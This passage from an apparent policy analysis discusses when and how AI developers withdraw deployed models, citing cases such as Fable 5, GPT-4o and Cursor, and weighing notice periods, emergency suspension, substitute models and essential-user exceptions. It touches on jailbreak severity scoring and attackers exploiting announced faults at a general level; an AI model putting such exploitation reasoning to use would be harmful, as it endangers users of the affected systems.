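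This comparison counts everyone's losses equally, which a company is unlikely to do. If a developer withdraws a model, customers who lose by it will soon cancel contracts, seek refunds and post angry complaints. The harm from keeping the model on sale falls largely on other people, and may cost the developer nothing unless those people can trace the harm to the model and sue. A developer could therefore keep selling a model long after withdrawing it would be better overall.

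Fable 5 belongs in the first row of the table, although it looks like a counterexample because it disappeared within days and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had used it for no more than three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. In addition, the government made the decision, and it did not have to refund subscribers or keep cloud partners happy. It could also threaten Anthropic with penalties far worse than losing customers.

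When officials reportedly asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, it resisted, perhaps partly because it depended on its customers, though it also sincerely argued that the weakness was minor. The government then came under pressure too. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the government's reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, though officials did not confirm this. A government can impose a withdrawal more easily than a developer can choose one, but it may still struggle to keep a popular model off the market for long.

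GPT-4o's return fits the mechanism, except that the number of dependent users mattered less than how strongly some of them felt and how easily they could make OpenAI hear them. Six months later, most people had moved to other models and OpenAI could retire GPT-4o. Dependence on a model can therefore shrink if the developer offers something better and waits.

The Cursor case is weaker evidence because only a small share of the tool's traffic used OpenAI's models and programmers had substitutes. Their dependence alone probably didn't change OpenAI's mind. The Pentagon's decision shows that dependence has limited influence. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company was useful to the military, and Anthropic kept its limits on use despite relying on federal contracts.

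A developer can usually withdraw a model more easily before launch than after. OpenAI, for example, took its long-horizon research model away from its own staff and later restored access, and it had no customers to compensate.

### Notice, substitutes and exceptions

Notice periods are the most familiar remedy, and they suit retirements and commercial disputes. OpenAI's 76 days' notice gave Cursor's users time to find an alternative, and OpenAI limited the risk by withholding new models during that period. Freezing a customer's access at its present level may often be better than either full supply or none. This worked in Cursor's case because OpenAI's capability concerns were mainly about Astra, which Cursor did not yet have.

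A long notice period would be a mistake when a model has a dangerous fault. If the fault has a 1% chance of causing serious harm each day, the chance of serious harm during a 60-day notice period is about 45% (1 − 0.99^60). Even at 0.1% a day, it is nearly 6%. Attackers would also learn from the announcement how long they had left to exploit the fault. Contracts therefore need an exception that lets a developer suspend a model immediately for safety reasons, even if customers dislike it.

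The difficulty is preventing a company from calling a commercial decision an emergency. A scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic and several partners began drafting after the Fable dispute, could help. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A contract could allow suspension without notice above a certain score and require ordinary notice below it.

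Someone still has to assign the score. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's report a low score, because other models could do the same things. Officials worried about a foreign intelligence service might have scored it much higher. An outside panel could settle the disagreement, but it would have to work within hours. A developer should also be free to suspend a model first and justify the score afterwards.

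Substitute models reduce the harm of losing access more than advance notice does, because they also help when access ends without warning. A business can test its software on a second model before it needs one, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. If an order against one company cuts off access to its models, the best substitute is a model from another company. But using two suppliers means sharing data with both and checking the safeguards of both.

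Keeping an old model running as everyone's substitute has its own risks. The model may have weaknesses that the developer fixed only in later versions. If thousands of businesses move to it on the same evening, there may not be enough computing power to serve them all, and any fault in the model will affect them all at once. A developer could rehearse by sending a small share of willing customers' traffic to the substitute for an hour each month. Some customers would get worse service during that hour, but they would discover any broken connections before an emergency.

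Exceptions for essential users are the hardest remedy to design. The government took two weeks to make one, restoring Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Gizmodo cites a complaint that the ban had meanwhile stopped American security professionals from using the models for defence. If the developer and officials had agreed on a list of essential users beforehand, hospitals and network defenders might have kept access throughout. Every exception also leaves the dangerous capability in use, and attackers would know which accounts were worth stealing. The list should be short, and each entry should expire unless the organisation shows that it has no adequate substitute.

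Anthropic cut off Americans in June only because it could not tell them from foreigners, so better identity checks would have allowed a narrower suspension. But checking every user's nationality would mean collecting identity documents from a huge number of people who have done nothing suspicious. It would also make it easier for the next order to exclude only foreigners, since American customers would keep their access and have little reason to object.
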